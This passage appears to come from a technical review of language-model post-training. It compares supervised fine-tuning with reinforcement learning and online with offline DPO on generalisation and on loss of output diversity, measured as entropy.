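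Later work weakens the first part of that contrast. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on two decision-making tasks when the data included varied prompts and worked reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) likewise finds that supervised fine-tuning can generalise as well as reinforcement learning when given enough data from a suitable source.

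The finding that online training reduces variety has held up better, though the effect isn't unique to online training. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that reinforcement learning and supervised training both made answers less diverse, and that reinforcement learning did so much more. The supervised model had learned from varied outside solutions, which may account for part of the difference. Too much supervised training can also severely reduce variety. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), prolonged supervised training cut the entropy of the model's predictions from 0.184 to 0.024. Single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed, from 15.2% to 15.8%, but the benefit of extra attempts shrank from 15.3 points to 11.2.

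Lanchantin and colleagues compared entropy during offline and online preference training. In math training, entropy fell sharply with GRPO and with both online and semi-online DPO. An entropy bonus didn't reliably keep it stable. Entropy fell less in chat training, perhaps because a reward model gives graded scores instead of marking each response right or wrong.

Entropy did not appear to fall with offline DPO, but the team measured it on the stored responses, which came from the starting model. The offline policy's own responses may have become just as repetitive, and this measurement could have missed it. The squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland found in offline DPO makes that plausible. Sampling new responses from the offline checkpoints would show whether this happened, without any further training.
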